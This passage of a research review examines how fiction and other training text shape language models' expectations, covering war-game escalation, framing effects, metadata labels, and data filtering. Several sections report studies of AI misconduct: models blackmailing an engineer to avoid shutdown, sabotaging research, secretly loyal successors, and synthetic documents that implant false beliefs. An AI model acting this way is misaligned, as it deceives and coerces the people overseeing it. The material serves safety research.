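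People wrote those instructions, so the competition is weak evidence of how models bargain when nobody tells them to be warm. Payne describes better evidence from an earlier tournament that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. Models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when opponents exploited them. Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to the situation. A shared body of stories can't easily explain such large differences, though the companies' training data may also have differed.

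Models are also fairly cooperative when they play only once. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had a Llama model turn the prisoner's dilemma into thousands of short stories about politics, business, sport and social life. Three models then each decided as one of the characters. Overall, they cooperated in roughly half of the stories, although standard game theory predicts that a self-interested player never would. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 percent of the time and with enemies 44 percent.

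The study had no human players, so it can't show whether models are more cooperative than people. Other evidence is mixed. Touchent cites research in which GPT-3.5 reproduced human tendencies towards cooperation and fairness. In the simulated Taiwan crisis, the experts were less aggressive than the models on some choices and more aggressive on others.

Jensen and colleagues' arms-control questions provide the closest available figures on international agreements. GLM refused to cooperate in 72 percent of responses and Gemini in 69 percent, while ERNIE cooperated in 59 percent and GPT in 56 percent. The format probably made the models look less cooperative than they were, because they could only accept or refuse. In a small follow-up that allowed "None of the above", 14 of 24 responses took that option, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached, which would continue the negotiation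 rather than lead to a showdown, as a refusal might in a film.

Stories in a prompt can also affect cooperation. *The Power of Stories* (2025) describes agents that received a story before playing a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or hold back. Some stories improved cooperation when all the agents received the same one, but the effect reversed when they received different stories. A story in the prompt can therefore influence a model's next decision, and not only towards conflict, though this result doesn't show what models retain from stories in their training data.

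### Deadlines, villains and writing style

Payne's scenarios already contain much of a thriller's plot. One of the two leaders is unpredictable and willing to take risks, some scenarios include a warning that an opportunity may not come again, and 12 of the 21 games have a deadline. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a useful tool, but it sometimes did so while playing the leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable. A model that launches a sudden attack in such a scenario may be accurately predicting how the text would continue.

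The deadlines also change the best strategy, because a losing player can wait for a better chance in an open-ended game but not on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with and without deadlines had different plots. GPT-5.2's last-minute strikes could therefore reflect dramatic convention, sensible play under the rules, or both.

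Jensen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of dramatic wording. They added sentences to otherwise identical crises, saying that the country's survival was at stake and that it could respond with a strategic nuclear strike. The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Style alone doesn't explain the increases, because a threat to a country's survival is new information and a good reason to consider stronger action.

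Changing the country made a larger difference. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 percent when North Korea made the decision and about 10 percent when the United States did. North Korea is a familiar villain in American films, but its government also makes nuclear threats in real life. The models sometimes referred to actual policy, such as China's commitment not to use nuclear weapons first, so the difference need not come from fiction.

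Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the facts fixed more strictly in *Framing Matters*, although their scenarios concerned medicine, law, moral dilemmas and personal obligations rather than war. They rewrote each scenario or its options in three ways and counted how often three small models changed their decisions. They also tested ordinary paraphrases, since models often change their answers when only the wording changes. The table gives the range across the three models.

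| What the rewriting changed | Decisions changed by the rewriting | Decisions changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|
| More vivid descriptions of one option | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Emphasis on different values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |

Vivid writing changed decisions no more often than a paraphrase did. This counts against the idea that exciting prose is enough to change a model's choice, but the rewriting was much milder than the prose of a thriller. For example, "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". Time had a larger effect, which suggests that a deadline might matter more than style.

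Changes in wording unrelated to fiction can also have large effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent versions of a group dilemma across 82 models. The models chose one option in 4.3 percent of responses when the wording stressed individual risk and in 68.8 percent when it was more cooperative. If a model behaves differently after someone rewrites a crisis as a thriller, that alone does not show that fiction is the cause, because the new version might also have stressed different risks.

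In Robinson and Burden's experiment, setting a story in an imaginary world had little effect on average cooperation rates. GPT-4o cooperated in 59 percent of stories in both real and imaginary settings, and the other two models' rates changed by at most four percentage points. The effect was much larger for some topics. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 98 percent of stories about real fifth-century politics but in only 37 percent of the imaginary ones. The researchers generated new stories for each setting, so the plots differed as well. Because both versions were stories, the comparison can't show how the models would respond to the same events in a government report.

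No published war game appears to have varied only the writing style. Researchers could adapt the test suggested for burglary cases by writing one crisis as a diplomatic cable, an article in a strategic studies journal and the opening of a thriller. They could add the same deadline to half of the copies. The journal article would help to show whether models learned to escalate from fiction or, as Rivera and colleagues proposed, from scholarly writing. If they learned it from scholarly writing, the journal version should produce at least as many attacks as the thriller.

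Such an experiment would also need to control who describes the results of each move. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that models in open-ended war games can determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world as a result. In the games that Rivera and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5 summarised each day's events for all eight countries. A dramatic summary could have made the next day's attacks more likely, even if the players had no tendency to escalate. Running the same game once with a model as narrator and once with fixed rules would show how much of the escalation came from the narration.

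## Labelling fiction during training

If stories distort a model's expectations, developers could keep them in the corpus and label them. A short label before each document, such as "novel", "news report" or "court record", might let the model learn how cases end in novels without treating this as evidence about real courts. Researchers call this metadata conditioning. The model could still write fiction, which matters because people often ask for it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* examined 573,453 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classified 34 percent as fiction, under a definition that included speculative scenarios and alternate histories.

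The closest experiments labelled false claims, web pages and bad habits rather than novels.

### What a label can change

Under the mixture formula, a label in the prompt sets the source weight directly. In the earlier example, a story-like opening sentence led the model to predict a trial about 40 percent of the time. Putting "court record" in front of the same sentence should reduce the weight on fiction almost to zero and the rate of trial predictions to about 2 percent.

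Labelling fiction during training could also reduce how much novels affect the model's predictions about real courts, because the model could link what it learns from a courtroom scene to the label. If fiction had raised the trial rate the model predicts within court records from 2 to 5 percent, labels might bring it back towards 2 percent.

Most prompts have no label, so a model trained on labelled text still has to infer what kind of text it is reading. An accurate label also does not correct bias in the source. If newspapers overrepresent trials, a model that recognises newspaper text will still learn their inflated rate of trials.

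### Warnings on false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a warning stops a model from believing a false document. They used synthetic document finetuning to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, normally one at a time. For each claim they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims came in four kinds:

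- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- false versions of events the model already knew about, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- false versions of events after its training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025

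The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. The short version said the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts. Another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

These warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. Even without warnings, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

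This makes a plain "fiction" label less promising. The idea that most criminal cases go to trial is wrong but plausible, so it is more like the claim about Roman concrete than the one about gravity. The warnings were also always within a few hundred words of the false text, whereas a novel's notice that its events are invented appears only once, before the story begins.

### Instructions to pretend

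Telling the model to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained it on synthetic conversations, each beginning with a system prompt that gave the false account, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they tested the model without the system prompt, it no longer treated the claims as true.

The switch from documents to conversations can't explain this by itself, because plain warnings in the conversations again helped only with egregious claims. The format still mattered, because an instruction to pretend didn't prevent belief in every claim when it was placed at the top of a document. It did prevent belief in the egregious claims, and it substantially lowered belief on a test in which the model had to choose between a full true account and a full false one.

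Slocum and colleagues suggest that when a model plays a role, training mainly changes whatever produces the role and leaves the model's usual truthful character alone. A simpler explanation is that training changes a model less when the text is easy to predict. A model that has just read a false account and been told to act on it can already predict the answers that follow, so it has little to learn from them. This would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that unsurprising keywords mostly didn't spread to other prompts. But the longer warning had little effect on plausible claims, even though it also summarised the false account, which should have made the document easier to predict.

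If predictability does matter, "crime novel" might be a better label than "false", which doesn't indicate what the text will contain. "Crime novel" would lead the model to expect trials and solved murders, so training on those scenes would change it less.

### Tags that leak

In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues also began every false document with the same short, meaningless tag, which the model didn't have to predict. Together with the ordinary web pages, the tag made models much less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but they still believed the claim when someone asked about it without the tag. The researchers wanted this result because they were trying to implant beliefs. For anyone hoping to contain the influence of fiction, the result means that a label can change when a model mentions something without changing what it believes.

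Sutradhar and Roger had more success tying beliefs to a tag in the experiment that put each false claim in a tag before its documents. A model trained on these documents alone scored between 0.56 and 0.77 for belief in the claims even without the tag, far above a reference level of 0.10. They reduced this leakage by adding ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, paired with the original model's answers. These and other chat examples made up 5.6 percent of the final mixture.

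The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. All three rates produced about the same belief when the tag was present, but belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level only at the lowest rate and rose at the two higher ones. Labelled novels might therefore affect answers to unlabelled questions less if training also included accurate answers to such questions and each story changed the model only slightly.

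### Web addresses as labels

Researchers who label ordinary web text usually want to train models more cheaply. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used a simple method:

1. Put the name of the website in front of each page, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. Train the model to predict the page, but not the website's name.
3. Leave out the names for the last 10 percent of training, so that the model also works without them.

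A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7 percent on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent. Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit apparently came from showing the model which pages belonged together. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave a smaller gain.

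The labels also gave users some control. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 percent with no address in the prompt, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" improved other scores. This is good evidence that a label can change how much a model draws on different kinds of text when it answers the same question.

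A label for fiction might not have the same benefits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses with Wettig and colleagues' topic and format labels, which include one for creative writing. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one given ordinary training on 100 billion, but the topic and format labels didn't speed up training. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from the three-step method, possibly because they used different data and tests.

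A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that topic and format labels did help when a language model wrote a specific description of each page instead of choosing from a fixed list. Fiction and nonfiction labels would be much coarser than either kind, so they would probably not make training faster. They could still make a model's expectations more accurate, but none of these studies measured that.

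### Strengthening or reversing a label

Although the topic and format labels didn't speed up training, they were useful for steering what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues exaggerated the effect of a label with this formula:

P(word | guided) ∝ P(word | no label) × [P(word | label) ÷ P(word | no label)]^γ

The label has no effect at γ = 0 and its normal effect at γ = 1. Higher values exaggerate its effect. With a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model completed "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" at γ = 1 by writing that his assassins feared he would threaten their power. At γ = 2 it gave the reason as "his taste in makeup", so the wrong label changed a factual claim as well as the style.

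Negative values of γ push the model away from a label, so a developer could in principle use a fiction label to subtract fiction's influence. Suppose the model predicts a trial 40 percent of the time with no label and 80 percent with the label "fiction". Setting γ to −1 would lower the prediction to 10 percent, −2 to about 2 percent, and −3 to 0.3 percent. Only someone who already knew the true rate could tell which setting was right. Fan and colleagues also warn that the formula's output is no longer a trustworthy probability.

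### When the prompt has no label

A model can come to depend on its labels. When Gao and colleagues put website names in front of every page until the end of training, the model's average score when tested without the names fell to 50.3 percent, more than five points below that of a model trained the ordinary way. Leaving the names out for the last tenth of training fixed this on their tests.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a problem that remained with short prompts even when half of the training text had no labels. They generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. A label could reveal one, three or all five of these. The table shows the percentage of sentences that models completed grammatically when the prompt had no label.

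| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | One choice labelled | Three choices labelled | Five choices labelled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
| 25 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 83.4 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 82.4 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with an equation of the same form as the mixture formula. Labels make it easier to learn what each kind of text contains, but the model gets less practice at working out the kind from the text itself. A long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. Fan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real text. Models trained with web addresses did better than models trained without them when the prompt included five worked examples, but hardly better when it included none.

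Short, ambiguous prompts are also where fiction should distort predictions most, so labels might help least where the problem is worst. However, a single label for fiction is most like the label that revealed one choice, which did no clear harm. Poor inference could even make some answers more accurate, such as advice to defendants, though it would make the model worse at continuing thrillers. If the model ignored the suspenseful style of a short prompt and gave fiction only its 1.9 percent share of the corpus, the predicted trial rate in the earlier example would fall from 40 to about 3.5 percent.

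Labels can also go at the end of a document. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained models to predict the label after reading the page, which gives them practice at recognising what kind of text it is. The detailed topic and format descriptions helped about as much at the end as at the beginning. The study didn't test whether this training made models better at recognising the kind of text from just a few words.

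### Learned trust in sources

A model might also learn from experience which sources to rely on. If its predictions about court reports get worse when it applies what it learned from novels and better when it applies what it learned from other court reports, training would favour keeping the lessons from each separate, even if no document explained that novels are invented. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this kind of learning. As Higuchi and colleagues describe the experiment, tags marking how reliable a source was helped a model prioritise better information during later training.

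Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect without tags and found little. They rewrote their false documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, invented but believable, or missing. This made no difference to how strongly models believed the claims, so models evidently don't discount a claim for lacking a reputable source, at least when 40,000 documents support it. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

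Learned trust is hard to apply to novels because much of their background detail is accurate. A model would have to learn that they are unreliable specifically about how cases end, and it could do that only if its corpus also contained enough factual text about case outcomes.

### Blaming a habit on the prompt

To stop models from picking up bad habits, researchers use inoculation prompting, a method much like the instruction to pretend. They add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it afterwards. Training a model on insecure computer code, for example, can make it behave badly in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the method to models trained on such code, using a system prompt that described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". Without that prompt, the trained models very rarely showed the wider misbehaviour.

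They had still learned it. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts about writing code did so to some degree, even one that described the code as secure. A model trained on labelled thrillers could have the same weakness. It might answer a plain question about burglary accurately, but give the frequencies found in fiction when a user mentions a detective or describes a threat in suspenseful language.

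*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that the method works better when the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour before training. This fits the idea that telling a model to pretend works by making the training text easy to predict. In some of the paper's tests, ordinary prompts often failed to produce harmful advice, perhaps because the model refused. A prompt to play a villainous adviser worked better.

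*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a variation meant to narrow the range of prompts that bring an unwanted habit back. Examples with the habit get the special prompt, while clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions not to show the habit. The equivalent for fiction would be to include factual accounts that mention detectives and threats, without the fiction label, so that the model wouldn't learn to respond to those words as it does to the label.

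### From single claims to frequencies

Slocum and colleagues' documents stated each false claim directly and repeatedly, whereas no single novel states how many cases go to trial. The extra training also contained nothing that consistently contradicted the false claims, while a pretraining corpus contains real court statistics. These differences suggest that labels could work better for fiction than warnings did for false claims. However, a warning could at least identify the false sentence. A fiction label applies equally to an accurate description of a police station and to an unlikely confession, and the confession is misleading because of how often such scenes appear.

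The timing also differs, because the experiments with warnings and pretence further trained finished assistants, while developers would probably label novels during pretraining, when the model is still learning what the labels mean. Gao and colleagues did use labels during pretraining, but a model could gain one point on ten general tests without changing what it expects of courts.

The experiment proposed earlier, which trains one model on stories where 80 percent of cases go to trial and another on stories where 20 percent do, could help show which label works best. Researchers could run it with the stories unlabelled, labelled "fiction", labelled "crime novel", or accompanied by an instruction to pretend. They would then remove the label and ask both models about real courts. The best label would be the one that left the smallest gap between the two models' answers.

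### Finding the fiction to label

Labelling is easy for books with a library catalogue entry and for sites that publish only fan fiction, which developers can identify by web address. Stories on blogs and forums are harder to label, and developers would need software to find them. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) reports F1 scores for classifiers that separate fiction from other writing. The F1 score combines the share of fiction that a classifier finds with the share of its fiction labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

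| Comparison | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| Fan fiction and nonfiction books | 0.996 |
| Third-person fiction and biography | 0.987 |
| Contemporary fiction and nonfiction books | 0.973 |
| First-person fiction and memoir | 0.964 |
| Fiction and nonfiction in HathiTrust, a digital library | 0.886 |

These scores would probably be lower on the web, where fiction is rare, than in the test of contemporary books, where fiction outnumbered nonfiction three to one. If 1.9 percent of the text is fiction, and a classifier finds 97 percent of it but wrongly flags 3 percent of everything else, about 61 percent of what it labels as fiction will be nonfiction. The errors would also be more likely in memoirs and vivid reports of real trials, the factual texts most like novels, so a model could learn to treat some of the best accounts of actual courtrooms as invented.

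A large language model might make fewer mistakes, but it costs much more. Classifying the WildChat conversations cost almost $1,000 and took several days, even after a word list had removed many that were probably nonfiction. At the same price per text, classifying the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication would cost about $17 million.

Some writing doesn't fit either label. A historical novel may describe a real trial accurately but invent what the lawyers said at dinner. Satire often copies the format of a news report, so a classifier that relied on format would label it as news. A plot summary is a factual account of invented events. Labelling individual passages, or adding a third label for mixed text, would help with some of these cases, but the classifier would have to make finer distinctions.

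True crime is the hardest genre to label usefully. It describes real murders and trials, so "nonfiction" is the correct label. But its writers choose cases for their drama, much as novelists do, so a model that relied on the label could still learn that most murders end in a long trial.

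## Removing fiction, reweighting it or adding other stories

Labelling stories leaves them all in the corpus. Developers could instead remove them, give them less weight or add other text to offset them. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests how any of these changes affects a model's estimate of how often cases go to trial. The closest controlled experiments concern the behaviour of AI systems, which are often villains in films and novels.

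### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves worse when its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in their text about AI:

- **Ordinary:** unfiltered web text.
- **Filtered:** the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining text.
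- **Bad examples added:** ordinary text plus about 1 percent generated documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions.
- **Good examples added:** ordinary text plus about 1 percent generated documents in which AI systems face similar situations and act well.

The generated documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI must design its successor, and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with what the developers intend. The researchers had generated documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect carried over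 to new situations. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Filtering alone lowered the misaligned share from 45 to 31 percent on the main questions and from 40 to 22 percent on the held-out ones. The drop is good evidence that text about AI had made the ordinary model's choices worse. But the filter removed news, research and fiction together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing fiction.

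Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, even though all the negative text stayed in the corpus. With both methods combined, the misaligned share was 4 percent before post-training and 7 percent afterwards, so filtering contributed little once the good examples were added.

All four models went through the same post-training. The last column shows their answers under a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples narrowed from 36 points to 25. With a system prompt that described the model only as an AI assistant, the shares were 41 and 12 percent.

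The model with bad examples improved the most and finished with fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the share of misaligned choices reached 67 to 74 percent and was still about 42 percent after post-training. Novels in an ordinary corpus are spread throughout pretraining, so post-training might correct their effects more easily than the effects of stories added at the end. But the researchers ran each version only once and had no firm explanation for the pattern.

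### Differences between AI behaviour and court cases

These results concern what a model expects of AI, so they apply to crime and courts only by analogy. Documents about AI describe the kind of character the model plays when it answers, whereas a novel about a burglary trial describes other people and so might have less effect on what the model does as an assistant.

There is no official record of how often AI systems deceive their developers, and Tice and colleagues could treat any drop in their score as an improvement. But a model that never predicted a trial would be wrong about the 2 percent of federal defendants who have one, so a developer who added too many stories about plea deals could make the model underestimate how often trials happen instead of overestimating it.

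The blocklist removed a subject from both fiction and nonfiction. Removing novels would leave other writing about trials in the training data, including news coverage that exaggerates them and official statistics that could correct a false impression.

### Science fiction as cause and remedy

Anthropic has blamed stories for a fault in its Claude models. In one of its tests, a model acting as a company's email assistant learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and found evidence that he was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

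In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour in Claude 4, but concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover the situation. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and a goal. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it most likely learned from science fiction.

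This applies the mixture formula's account of a story-like prompt to AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that the model was continuing a story about some other character. The result doesn't show that the character came from science fiction. Anthropic has also more broadly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). That description would include news articles and safety research. Kutasov and colleagues didn't retrain the model without science fiction, so its role remains a hypothesis.

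To test stories as a remedy, researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of generated fiction about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Misconduct fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

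In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the characters' reasoning and emotions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether those details mattered or whether any stories about kind AI characters would have worked. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred responses.

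Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They rewrote public-domain books to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. This produced about 880 million tokens, over 60 times the 14 million in Anthropic's first test. They also generated 28,872 stories about a virtuous character represented by a special symbol. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents written about the test situations. The researchers suggest that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply lessons from a friendly adventure to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic used more capable models and built its stories around principles, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

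### Models trained without books

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing whole categories of text. They divided the Pile into nine categories and, for each one, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the other eight. They then trained every model to answer questions and compared its performance with that of one trained on the whole Pile. The table shows the percentage change in performance for five of the categories.

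| Category removed | Share of the Pile (%) | All questions | Common-sense questions | Toxic text written | Toxic text recognised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Books | 6.9 | −2.7 | −6.5 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Legal text | 9.0 | −0.6 | −2.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1 | −0.3 | −4.4 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Social media and forums | 1.2 | +0.4 | −3.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

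Removing books did more harm to question answering than removing a larger amount of legal text. Only removing Common Crawl, which makes up more than a quarter of the Pile, lowered the average score more. But the common-sense scores seem unreliable. They fell by 3.5 percent when the researchers removed barely 1 percent of the text, and they fell whichever of the nine categories was removed. The model trained on everything may have scored unusually well, which would make every removal look harmful.

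The fall in toxic writing is also less certain than it looks. It is an average across three measures, and most of it comes from one of them, on which the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score.

The books category also contains a lot of nonfiction. By Reisner's count, only about a third of the titles in Books3, the largest book collection in the Pile, are fiction, so some of the lost knowledge probably came from history, biography and popular science. The Norwegian experiment tested fiction and nonfiction separately, and only fiction lowered the average score, so removing novels alone might hurt performance less than removing all books.

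Longpre and colleagues trained one model without books and another without legal text. These models would have suited a test of beliefs about courts, but the researchers didn't ask either one how criminal cases end.

A proper test would also have to check that any change came from removing the fiction and not from having less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) made a similar check with a small training corpus in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less.

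To test the effect of fiction, researchers could train one model on ordinary text, a second on the same text without the fiction, and a third on the same text without an equal amount of randomly chosen nonfiction. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so three models of that size would cost roughly $105,000.

### What a model might lose without fiction

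Fiction contains a lot of dialogue, and BERT predicted novels much better after training on them. A model trained without fiction would probably be worse at writing conversations and stories, which many users ask for. Its prose might also be less varied, since the Norwegian model with extra fiction wrote the most varied text.

Novels also describe what characters want, what they hide and how they misread each other. Removing novels from the training data could make a model worse at judging people's intentions, but the evidence for this is indirect. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate models with 1.7 billion parameters on different kinds of web text. The model trained on narrative text did well on questions about social situations and on working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little better than chance on difficult science questions.

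Most of that narrative text was news, and the rest included blogs. A model trained only on news did worse on the social questions, which suggests personal accounts were more useful than reporting. Novels could also be more useful than reporting, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The news model also had one of the lowest average scores, whereas newspapers helped the Norwegian model most, so a text's value seems to depend heavily on the tests and on what else the model trains on.

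Wettig and colleagues came closer to testing a reduction in fiction with their tuned mix of formats, which cut creative writing from 1.9 to 0.3 percent of the text and transcripts from 2.5 to 0.1 percent. The model's score on the same test of social situations fell from 49.9 to 47.4, but its average over nine tests rose from 51.6 to 53.4. When they tuned topics as well, the social score recovered to 49.3. The reduction in fiction may not have caused the drop, because the drop was small and the mix changed many other formats.

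Removing fiction might also make a model worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues found that the models trained with the strictest toxicity filters wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. Similarly, a model trained without thrillers might learn too little about how stories are written. It could then treat fictional events as fact when a user pasted in a page of a novel, or when plot summaries remained in the corpus.

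### Four ways to correct a skewed prior

The table uses the mixture formula to make a rough comparison of the options. It applies each option to the earlier example, in which fiction made up 1.9 percent of the training text and the model predicted a trial about 40 percent of the time after a story-like opening.

| Remedy | Predicted chance of a trial | Tested on crime, courts or conflict? |
|---|---:|---|
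| No change | 40% | – |
| Remove 97 percent of the fiction | 4% | No |
| Reduce fiction to 0.3 percent of the text | 12% | No |
| Add court statistics in tables | 40% | No |
| Add true accounts written as scenes, equal in amount to the fiction | 28% | No |
| Correct the model in post-training or with retrieved statistics | No estimate | War games and neighbourhood safety, but not court outcomes |

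#### Removal and lower weight

Removing fiction has the largest effect in this example, but the 4 percent figure depends on plot summaries not making up for the missing novels. Removal would also leave the model poor at predicting what happens next in a thriller.

Giving fiction a lower weight keeps some of it for dialogue and style. Wettig and colleagues' tuned mix shows how a developer could do this for one subject. They set the proportions of topics and formats independently, so creative writing should make up about 0.3 percent of the text about crime and law, the same share as in the rest of the mix. Fiction's share of the text on crime and law is the one most likely to affect what a model believes about trials. Wettig and colleagues did not ask their model about crime.

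#### Added text

Court tables don't change what the model predicts after a story-like prompt, because they don't resemble it. They should help more when someone asks directly for a percentage. To change what the model predicts after a dramatic opening, the added text would have to open in a similar way and then usually end in a plea. It could describe real cases, such as one in which a frightened defendant discusses an offer with his lawyer and accepts it. Under the formula, invented stories with the same endings would work about as well, which is consistent with Anthropic's success with stories about well-behaved AI.

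Developers would need to match only the fiction about crime, not all the fiction in the corpus. They could also rewrite existing stories, but in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* rewriting worked less well than removal. When a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the new text carried over the larger model's own biases.

Rivera and colleagues' explanation for escalation in war games suggests that training text also has too few accounts of crises that end peacefully. An article in The Decoder gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example, but historians have written about it at length, so less famous disputes that diplomats settled quickly would illustrate the gap better. If the explanation is right, adding detailed accounts of such disputes to the training data should make models less aggressive, but no published experiment appears to have tried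 this.

#### Post-training

The most direct evidence that models can be corrected after pretraining comes from research on conflict. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to the design of a recent war game and substantially reduced escalation. This shows that users can change a model's decisions without retraining it, whatever caused the escalation, though not that the model's underlying expectations changed.

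Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) draws a similar lesson about post-training from how aggressively GPT-4-Base acted in the war game led by Rivera. That comparison is weaker because the models differed in more than post-training.

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect of corrective training depends on the kind of examples used. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked equally well and improved behaviour on a broader test.

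By analogy, training a model to answer "2 percent" when asked what share of federal defendants go to trial might correct that answer and little else. Training it on examples that explain why defendants accept pleas, and that apply the explanation to different cases, might also improve the advice it gives after an arrest. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches.

#### Retrieval

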